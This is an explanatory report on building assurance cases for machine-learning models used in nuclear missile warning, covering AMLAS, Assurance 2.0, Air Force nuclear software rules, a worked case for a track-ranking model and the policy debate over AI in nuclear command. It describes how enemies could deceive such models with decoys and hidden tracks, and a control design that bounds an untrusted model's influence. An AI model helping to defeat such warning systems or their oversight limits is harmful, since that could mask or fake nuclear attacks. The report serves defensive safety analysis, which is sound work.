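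*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out reusable argument patterns and a six-stage process that runs alongside the development of a machine-learning component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking and says that the process produces 34 items of safety evidence. AMLAS covers models trained on labeled examples before they enter service, and its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). Developers could include deliberate attacks under robustness, but they would have to supply the threat model themselves.

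The most direct treatment of hostile inputs is *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), written by outside advisers for Britain's civil nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). It describes fragility under small input changes as a general property of machine learning, not a fault of particular products. It calls a safety case that ignores security threats "incomplete and unconvincing" and recommends backing up AI with diverse safeguards. It also states that adversarial attacks require direct access to the model and its inputs. This understates the risk, because the report's own example of a T-shirt that hides its wearer from a detector needs no access to the input data.

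The same report reviews UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles. The advisers found that much of it repeats older standards but thought its lists of common pitfalls could supply defeaters. Reviewers of a warning model would have to add entries for decoy missiles and dazzled satellites.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby restrict arguments to five kinds of building block and ask for strict logical deduction wherever possible. Engineers must also search systematically for defeaters, and the finished case should be *indefeasible*, meaning that no remaining doubt could overturn it. This standard is very hard to meet when an enemy is looking for ways to overturn the case.

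Engineers can deal with a defeater by disproving it, by reducing the danger, or by accepting it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for an acceptable doubt and leaves that choice to the people building the case. If they can't remove or reduce a significant doubt, the case does not support its top claim.

### The US rules for nuclear-weapon software

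*Nuclear surety* is the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Four standards require "positive measures" to prevent unauthorized use, inadvertent use, security breaches and nuclear explosions in accidents. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) turns these standards into detailed rules.

The manual, as amended in 2022, covers software that handles data for targeting, arming, launching, releasing, authorizing or monitoring the use of a nuclear weapon. Missile warning isn't on that list, so a warning model would probably fall outside the rules, even though its output could contribute to a president's decision to order a launch.

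The manual requires an independent team to check the most critical software for sabotage as well as mistakes, and it requires command messages to be protected against forgery. These rules protect the software and its messages, but they don't ensure that what a sensor observes is real, because a missile's plume carries no digital signature that a computer could check.

A warning model would have trouble meeting some of the rules even if they applied. Reviewers should be able to read and audit all the source code, but a neural network's behavior depends mostly on its learned parameters, which nobody can audit by reading them. Software must also return to a safe state after a serious fault. This works for weapons because the manual treats a failure to send a launch signal as a reliability problem, not a safety problem, but a warning system is not in a safe state if it fails to report an attack.

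One rule for weapons would carry over well to a program that merges infrared and radar data. If a weapon combines two independent navigation sources that use different physics, the sources may not need their own independent analysis. The software that combines them would most likely need the strictest kind, because an error there could undo the benefit of having two sources.

In June 2025, more than 80 experts met to rewrite the manual, partly to keep up with emerging technology and cybersecurity requirements, according to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*. They expected to publish the new version later that year.

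### A case for ranking infrared tracks

Suppose a ground station's older software finds possible missile tracks, and a warning model sorts them so that officers see the most suspicious ones first. The model can't delete tracks, and it sends nothing to NORAD or Strategic Command. As in the earlier examples, officers review ten tracks a minute.

The top claim should be more precise than "the model is robust to adversarial inputs", which is too vague to test. It could be that during any missile attack, the model places at least one of the missiles among the first 20 tracks, whatever an enemy does to deceive it. Officers would reach that missile within two minutes and start looking for others. The table divides this claim into smaller ones and gives the strongest defeater for each. Two areas have a second defeater that is easier to deal with.

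| Area | Sub-claim | Evidence available | Defeater | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | Engineers have listed everything an enemy could do to deceive the model | Intelligence, decoy trials, red-team reports | The enemy has a method that nobody listed | Open |
| Model | Under every listed attack, a missile stays in the first 20 | Adaptive attacks, certificates, formal verification | A listed attack changes the track by more than the proofs cover | Narrowed |
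| Surroundings | The model receives accurate tracks | Sensor trials, physics checks, comparison of two satellites | A decoy or bright light distorts the data before any check | Narrowed |
| Surroundings | Every track stays on the list | A verified comparison program | The model's software drops a track | Answered |
| Operators | Officers review 20 tracks in two minutes and recognize the missile | Timed drills with deceptive data | Officers behave differently in a real crisis | Narrowed |
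| Changes | The center runs only the version that reviewers approved | An independent rebuild and comparison | Someone installs an untested version | Answered |
| Changes | The evidence stays valid while the model is in service | Regular retesting, reports from spies | The enemy secretly steals the model or develops a new weapon | Open |

Engineers can answer the two defeaters marked "answered" because neither depends on what an attack looks like. A proof that no track disappears holds whether the track is a missile, a decoy or a bird. Using a method in the Air Force manual, an independent team can catch an untested version by rebuilding the software from its source code and comparing the result, bit by bit, with what the developer delivered. For a warning model, the comparison would have to include the file of learned parameters.

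More evidence can reduce the doubts marked "narrowed" without removing them. For example, engineers can run a trial to measure how much one kind of decoy distorts a track, then check whether their proofs cover a distortion of that size.

Some engineers summarize an assurance case by counting its defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes *Baconian probabilities*, written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters and x is the number that engineers have resolved. The case in the table would score 2|7. If its writers added ten minor defeaters and resolved them all, it would score 12|17, but the enemy would be no less likely to succeed. Officials should therefore ask which defeaters remain rather than how many.

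### Why the list of attacks is the weakest step

An assurance case can't use failed attacks to show that its list of attacks is complete. As the record of broken image defenses shows, failed attacks provide little evidence about methods that nobody has thought of.

Similar cases for other AI systems have the same weakness. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a case about the misuse of AI for hacking. The case includes the claim that monitoring "detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day" and a defeater against the evidence for that claim, but no explanation of whether the doubt would be mitigated or accepted.

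Officials could roughly estimate how many possible deceptions have been missed by asking two teams to list them separately. Suppose the first team lists 40, the second lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all possible deceptions, there are 30/0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists contain 46 different deceptions, so about four are missing.

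Biologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations, but it probably gives too low a number here. It assumes that every deception is equally easy to think of and that the teams think independently. Both teams will list the obvious deceptions and miss the strange ones, and people with the same training and intelligence reports will overlook the same things. So a small estimate wouldn't show that the list was complete, although a large one would be a good reason to distrust it.

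If officials think there is a 40 percent chance that the enemy has a working attack method that the assurance case doesn't list, the case can't justify more than 60 percent confidence in its top claim, however strong the other evidence is. By the standard in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, that much doubt would defeat the case.

### Limiting the model's influence instead

Engineers could instead make the top claim that no model output, however wrong, can change the warning assessment beyond a stated limit. For the ranking model, the limit could be a 30-second delay in an officer's review of any track.

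A short trusted program could enforce it. The program starts with the older software's order and lets the model move tracks forward, but allows no more than five tracks to overtake any other. If at most k tracks can overtake and officers review s tracks a minute, then

longest delay = k/s = 5/10 = 0.5 minutes

The program must count how many times a track is overtaken during its entire wait. If the count restarted whenever the list was refreshed, an enemy who controlled the model could push the same missile back five places with every refresh.

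The model would still be useful. In a list of 200 tracks, it could move the five most suspicious ones from the bottom to the front. Officers would then see them within 30 seconds instead of after almost 20 minutes.

This claim needs no evidence that the model resists attack. The limit holds even if the enemy wrote the model, provided the model's software can't affect anything else. Engineers therefore don't have to list the ways an enemy might deceive the model. They could also retrain it often without repeating the safety argument, although they would still want to test whether each version ranked ordinary tracks well.

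The case needs much more evidence about everything else:

- **The trusted program.** Engineers must prove that it enforces the limit for every order the model could propose.
- **Other channels.** The model must not be able to show officers a score, color a track or slow the computer.
- **Staffing.** Officers must keep reviewing ten tracks a minute. If the center came to rely on the model and cut its staff until they reviewed only five, the longest delay would double to a minute.
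- **The older software.** The center must keep it in service and maintain it, because the limit is measured against its order.
- **Judgment.** The order of the tracks must not change what officers conclude from them.

The last item has the strongest defeater, because absurd tracks at the top of the list could still make officers suspect a faulty sensor. The center could run drills in which a red team chooses the order. If the order led to no wrong assessments in 300 independent drills, the rule of three would put the rate of such errors below about 1 percent under similar conditions. The separate team described earlier, which never sees the model's output, would give stronger protection.

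The Air Force manual uses a stricter version of this approach for weapons. Software that developers update continuously may not send data or commands to nuclear-critical software. It may only receive status information, over a one-way link, so it cannot influence the nuclear-critical software. A ranking model has to send output to officers, so a warning center would have to justify a small influence.

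The claim is also narrow, because the older software and the officers remain as easy to deceive as before. It suits only uses in which the model has little influence. Software that hid 80 percent of false tracks from officers would have a large influence by design, so its owner would have to show that it didn't hide real missiles.

### Nimrod and the danger of arguing for safety

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who must show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. This is *confirmation bias*, and a well-drawn assurance case may make the bias harder to notice.

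Critics of safety cases often point to the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. On September 2, 2006, one caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributed the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

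The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Work on it ended in March 2005, about 18 months before the fire. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the safety case as a documentary exercise rather than an analytical one.

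A warning model could encourage the same assumption, since it might run for 30 years without missing an attack only because nobody attacked. The Nimrod safety-case team could have found the hot pipe by inspecting the aircraft, but reviewers of a warning model would be looking for an enemy's secret plan.

The Nimrod safety case was badly done, so its failure doesn't show that a careful one would fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends that people writing a safety case treat their own bias as a defeater they must address. Officials could go further and pay a second team to write the strongest case that the model is unsafe.

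### Who could review a secret case

Outsiders can't check an assurance case whose evidence includes secret sensor data and intelligence about enemy weapons. Reviewers would need security clearances, technical skill and enough independence to reject the model.

The British approach to software in nuclear plants has two "legs". Developers must show that they built the system well, and an independent team must check the finished product and its tests. The Air Force manual defines independence in more detail. The reviewing team can't belong to the developer's company or share a manager with the developers below the head of a major command or agency. Former reviewers can't join the developers for at least three years, and the team keeps its test methods secret from the developers. The team reports signs of sabotage directly to the Air Force's safety office.

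The Department of Defense has also used cleared groups to review whole weapon systems. An older manual describes a safety study group that receives, on a strict need-to-know basis, analyses of how people might defeat a weapon's safeguards. The group also identifies any safety criteria that are unmet or waived. A similar group could review a warning model, but its members would work for the government that wanted to use the model, and they might share the developers' beliefs about the enemy.

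A bounded-influence case would be easier for outsiders to review. They could check the overtaking rule and the trusted program without seeing the model, its training data or any intelligence about foreign missiles. A government might publish the program and invite people to try to break it. The drills and staffing records would probably remain secret, so outsiders would have to rely on security-cleared reviewers to check whether officers examined ten tracks a minute.

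## Where analysts disagree on using machine learning in nuclear warning

Officials must decide how much doubt about an enemy's methods they can accept, however well engineers argue their case. Some analysts would keep machine learning out of nuclear warning altogether, some would allow it in limited roles, and some think the United States needs it to respond in time. Others blame the policy that gives leaders only minutes to act on a warning.

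In 2017 the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, held three workshops with specialists in AI and nuclear security. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) described three camps in this early debate. "Complacents" thought nuclear war was too complex for AI to change much. "Alarmists" feared that AI would upset the nuclear balance, and some would never trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision. "Subversionists" focused on an enemy's ability to trick the software, but drew different conclusions from it. A state that can hide its missile launchers from a rival's AI may feel safer, while a state that thinks it can hide a first strike may be more willing to launch one.

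### Keeping machine learning out

*Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019) makes the clearest case for keeping machine learning out of nuclear warning. It argues that a nuclear deterrent must always let authorized people detect an attack and respond, and must never let anyone else launch. Adversarial examples threaten the ability to detect an attack, and years of research had produced no robust solution by then. Engineers also can't examine what a model has learned as closely as they can examine hand-written rules.

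Some analysts recommend that governments write purchasing rules that exclude machine learning from nuclear surveillance as well as command. For warning, they prefer redundant sensors that detect different physical phenomena. They would still allow machine learning in some supporting work, such as monitoring supply chains for signs of tampering.

They would treat *entangled* systems, which serve both nuclear and conventional forces, as nuclear, or at least require a thorough risk assessment before adding machine learning to them. The SBIRS satellites provide both strategic and theater warning, so this advice would cover Northrop Grumman's track software even if the Space Force wanted it only for theater warning.

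Avin and Amadae's conclusion is about what is possible "currently", but the defenses researchers have broken since 2019 give little reason to revise it. Their comparison with existing systems is weaker, because they explain why a model adds new weaknesses but don't measure how easily an enemy could deceive the software warning centers already use.

### Allowing it in limited roles

Avin and Amadae endorsed a similar recommendation in a 2018 report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit. In a milder assessment published by the same organization, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Hruby and Miller (2021) call AI in nuclear-weapon systems "neither all good or all bad" and say its adoption appears inevitable. They reject automated retaliation as highly risky but include early warning among the possible uses. They want systems rigorously tested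 against poisoned training data and deceptive inputs before any deployment, and checked continuously afterward. They add that methods for testing military AI were still at a very early stage.

Several other writers offer similarly conditional support. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, argue that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning if governments implement it properly, but that improper use could have "world-ending effects". *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), likewise says AI can improve strategic warning but warns of new vulnerabilities that could lead to unintended escalation. Agahi argues that AI may detect launches well but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat, so she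 wants it to support human judgment rather than replace it.

If officials applied Hruby and Miller's testing requirement strictly, they would have trouble approving any model in a role where fooling it could hide an attack, because no test yet covers methods that an enemy has kept secret. In such roles, supporting machine learning on these conditions would have nearly the same result as excluding it.

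Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists six traits of lower-risk uses, which gives officials a more specific way to choose. The table applies those traits to a model that ranks tracks within a fixed limit on delay, like the one described earlier, and to a filter that removes tracks from officers' screens.

| Trait of a lower-risk use | Ranking with a limit on delay | Removing tracks |
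| --- | --- | --- |
| Low stakes | Partly: the model can delay a track only slightly | No: the model can hide a missile |
| Companies also pursue it commercially | No close equivalent | No close equivalent |
| Time for human review | Yes: officers still see every track | Only in peacetime |
| Clear criteria for evaluation | Yes for the delay, no for ranking during an attack | Only on ordinary tracks |
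| Operators can isolate it if it fails | Yes: they can return to the older order | Only if they keep the rejected tracks |
| Ways to limit the damage | Yes: the older software still runs | Few once an attack has begun |

### Using it to gain time

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that the United States may need AI because Russian and Chinese weapons are reducing the time available to respond. They cite a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile could arrive six minutes after launch. They consider three other responses: building forces that can survive a first strike, attacking first when intelligence shows an enemy is preparing to strike, and threatening rivals with equally short notice. Their fourth option is a system that detects an attack, chooses a response the president has approved in advance, and directs the forces to carry it out.

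They concede that AI "is no panacea" and would ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". A simple calculation supports this. If a satellite needs one minute to detect a missile that takes six minutes to arrive, five minutes remain. In Blair's timeline, about five minutes pass between the president's decision and the first US launches. Even if software classified the missile instantly, the president would have no time left to think. So better warning software alone can't preserve the option of launch under attack against the fastest weapons. The government would have to prepare its response in advance, as Lowther and McGiffin propose, or accept that it might have to respond after the missile hit.

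Luke O'Brien replied within a month in *Whither Skynet?* (O’Brien, 2019), which argues in its full title that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Five years after their first article, Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. In their newer proposal, several algorithms with different designs would examine the infrared data. The system would pass an assessment forward only if they all agreed. Otherwise, a person would step in.

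This rule would catch many accidental errors, but, as with dual phenomenology, an enemy who wants a delay only has to make the algorithms disagree. If a deception has an independent 30 percent chance of fooling each of four algorithms, they disagree about 75 percent of the time. A person must then step in, which uses up the time the system was meant to save. The rule also gives less protection if the algorithms share weaknesses.

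Lowther and McGiffin also argue that rivals won't wait. They say Russia and China "are not constrained by the same moral dilemmas" as the United States. They cite Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, who said that Perimeter, Russia's automated retaliation system, was working and had been improved. Geist and Lohn found repeated claims in Russian state media that Perimeter uses some kind of AI. But Perimeter is for ordering retaliation, so neither Yesin's statement nor the media claims show that Russia uses machine learning to interpret warning data.

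The evidence for China is more relevant, since Richter and Tom found Chinese military research on using machine learning to merge sensor readings. But that research doesn't show that China has put such software into service. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study by the research organization CNA for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) considered it likely that the United States, Russia and China would all explore nuclear uses of AI. Two years later, Lin wrote that nobody outside government knew how any country used AI for a specific purpose in nuclear command and control.

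Even if rivals adopt machine learning for nuclear warning, the United States may not need to follow. Better Russian warning software would not make Russian missiles arrive sooner. Avin and Amadae point out that the United States could lose the most if Russia's nuclear command system malfunctioned. By the same reasoning, Americans would be safer if Russia's warning system became more reliable, and in more danger if it became easier to deceive.

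### Removing the need for speed

In *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023), Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues mainly criticize the policy of launch under attack. They think machine learning could help operators cope with growing amounts of data, but that the policy encourages leaders to trust a warning before anyone has proved it. They would replace it with "decide under attack", an idea they credit to James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. After a warning, a president could order a strike for later and cancel it if the warning was false. The order would stand if the president died or lost contact. This would give officers more time to check the model's output while the president kept the ability to respond.

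Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could exploit the delay by faking a warning on several systems at once, waiting for the president to give the order, and then cutting communications so that nobody could cancel it. They answer that after a false alarm, alternative channels would still be intact. That reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If 1 percent of cancellations failed to arrive, one in 100 delayed orders given on a false alarm would still end in a nuclear strike.

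The proposal also depends on weapons surviving a first strike. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of US silo-based missiles probably survive. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting would mean accepting many American deaths and perhaps losing the country's leaders. But firing back sooner wouldn't stop the missiles already in flight.

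AI could also weaken this option by helping an enemy find the weapons that are meant to survive. The New Republic reports that John Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called the widespread use of AI to monitor other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing". Geist and Lohn show how hard it would be to act on such information. Even an attacker who knew a launcher's position when firing at it would need three large warheads with a ten-minute flight time to cover everywhere the launcher could have moved. But they warn that a state may panic if it merely believes a rival can find its launchers.

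### What the model would replace

Analysts disagree largely because some compare a warning model with a perfect system, while others compare it with the people and software already in use. Geist and Lohn note that the lack of data from real nuclear wars limits human judgment as well as machine learning. They also say that testers cannot imagine every possible attack on any military system. Their workshop participants expected the danger to be greatest soon after AI made a new capability possible, and to fall as the technology improved and people came to understand its limits.

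Lin uses the false alarm of November 1979 to argue the other side. He thinks an AI that combined all the warning data would "almost certainly" have interpreted the simulated attack as real, because a realistic simulation contains everything a real attack would produce. Someone had to look outside that data to discover the mistake. This is a strong argument against letting a model make the final decision, but a weaker argument that machine learning is worse than older software, because the older computers also displayed the attack as real. Officers could still call the sensor sites with a model in place, if the center gave them the time and a separate line.

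Supporters and critics also often discuss different errors. Northrop Grumman's 80 percent reduction applies to false tracks on ordinary days, and operators presumably dismiss nearly all of them before they reach a national command center. The software therefore wouldn't reduce the danger of accidental war by 80 percent. Of the three false alarms described earlier, a better classifier might have prevented only the Soviet one of 1983.

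A defense ministry could settle part of this dispute by giving the same red team equal time and money to deceive the older software, the warning model and the officers, first separately and then together. This wouldn't prove that any of them was safe from a hostile state, but it would show which was easiest for that team to fool. If the team needed a month to deceive the older software and a year to deceive the model, the risk of deception would be a weak reason to exclude the model. No published test of this kind appears to exist.

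### Whether a state would take the risk

A state that deceived a rival's warning system could bring a nuclear strike on itself, so it would need a strong reason to try. According to Falcone and colleagues, a major nuclear power is more likely to hide real missiles to make a first strike more effective. Terrorists or a weaker state are more likely to fake an attack, perhaps to start a war between two other countries.

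The advantage of hiding a first strike depends on the victim's forces. Suppose the victim has 400 warheads on land and 800 on submarines at sea, and the strike destroys 80 percent of the land-based warheads still on the ground. If the victim detects the strike and launches everything in time, the attacker faces 1,200 warheads. If the deception works, it still faces 880. Few leaders would start a nuclear war for that difference. But if the victim has only 60 warheads, all on land, and the strike destroys 90 percent of them, a successful deception reduces the retaliation from 60 warheads to six. This supports Lin's principle that nobody can judge the risks of AI apart from a country's nuclear posture.

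A large attack would also be hard to hide. If each of 50 missiles has an independent 90 percent chance of escaping detection, the chance that all 50 escape is about 0.5 percent. But a deception that exploited one weakness in the model might work on every missile of the same type, in which case the chances wouldn't be independent.

An attacker could also misjudge its ability to deceive a rival's warning software. Geist and Lohn imagine a state convinced that it has found a launch pattern the software will classify as safe. That belief could start a war even if the deception failed.

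A state might interfere with nuclear warning without meaning to. In a conventional war, it could try to blind or deceive satellites that detect its shorter-range missiles but are also used for nuclear warning. Avin and Amadae warn that an attacker may regard interference with a shared system as conventional, while the victim sees an attack on its nuclear capabilities. Fear of nuclear retaliation does little to deter an attacker that doesn't realize it is risking it.

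Intelligence about decoys, exercises and war plans could show that a rival was preparing to deceive a warning system. Finding no such evidence would be much less informative, because a state would try to hide a good deception until it was needed.

### How much secrecy helps

Geist and Lohn say an enemy can manipulate a model's inputs without access to the model, because attacks that work on one model often work on others. But they add that this may be harder in nuclear matters, where an attacker might not know all the inputs or the categories the software uses. The image experiments described earlier suggest that secrecy makes attacks less reliable but not impossible.

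Secrecy also leaves an attacker unsure whether its deception will work, which could discourage a cautious leader. But it can't correct a leader who is wrongly confident of success. If a government's model had done well against a strong red team, the government might deter such a leader by revealing some of the results while keeping the model secret.

Geist and Lohn consider whether a state could give its rival the algorithm that advises its own leaders on escalation, so that neither side misjudges the other. They admit that the rival might use this knowledge to subvert the software or to provoke the state as far as possible without triggering escalation. Still, they think designers should aim for software that remains secure even if an enemy obtains it, as cryptographers do with ciphers. No image classifier usable for warning has met that standard. Sharing one would let a rival calculate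 attacks on it directly, so its owner would have to keep it secret and plan for its theft.

Two red teams of similar skill could measure how much secrecy protects the model. One would have a copy of the model, and the other would have only what a foreign intelligence service could probably learn. If the first succeeded in 80 percent of its attempts and the second in 20 percent, secrecy would be valuable for as long as it lasted. Engineers could then retrain the model and repeat the first team's successful attacks. If most still worked, retraining would do little to protect the system after someone stole the model.

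### Whether limits on the model would last

Giving machine learning a limited role is a good compromise only if the role stays limited. Geist and Lohn expect AI to gain influence over escalation and even launch decisions "eventually or gradually", and some of their workshop participants warned of pressure to use it before it was mature. People used to reliable software in everyday life may trust it too much in a nuclear crisis. The participants most comfortable with computers influencing such decisions tended to be younger.

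The newer proposal from Lowther and McGiffin describes a system with a manual mode, which speeds up detection and suggests one of the president's preselected responses, and an automatic mode, which can authorize the response itself. They imagine a president switching to automatic during a crisis and telling the enemy so. Software that officials had approved as an aid to warning would then be part of a system that could start a nuclear strike without further human approval.

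Machine learning's role can also grow without anyone changing the rules. Falcone and colleagues open with a fictional technician who used to check each warning against the raw sensor data. After a modernization program, his job is the same, but he has less than two minutes to report and can no longer see the data he would need to disagree with the software. CNA lists declining operator skills and shorter decision times among the risks of using AI in nuclear operations. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* warns that conventional uses of AI may also speed up a crisis and leave leaders less time to decide.

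History gives some reason to think that limits can last. Lowther and McGiffin themselves recount that the United States has used automation in nuclear command and control since the 1960s, but its leaders were reluctant to let computers make higher-level assessments or launch decisions. That restraint lasted through the rest of the Cold War. But those leaders were resisting an explicit transfer of authority, which is easier to notice than a gradual loss of time, staff and access to data.

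Lin thinks limits on AI would be hard to verify even with very intrusive inspections, so international agreements may not help much. But a government could monitor its own warning center by having auditors record each year how many officers review tracks, how long they have, whether they can see the raw data, and how often they overrule the model in drills. If the time for each review fell from five minutes to two over a few years, the model's influence would have grown even if its official role was still advisory.
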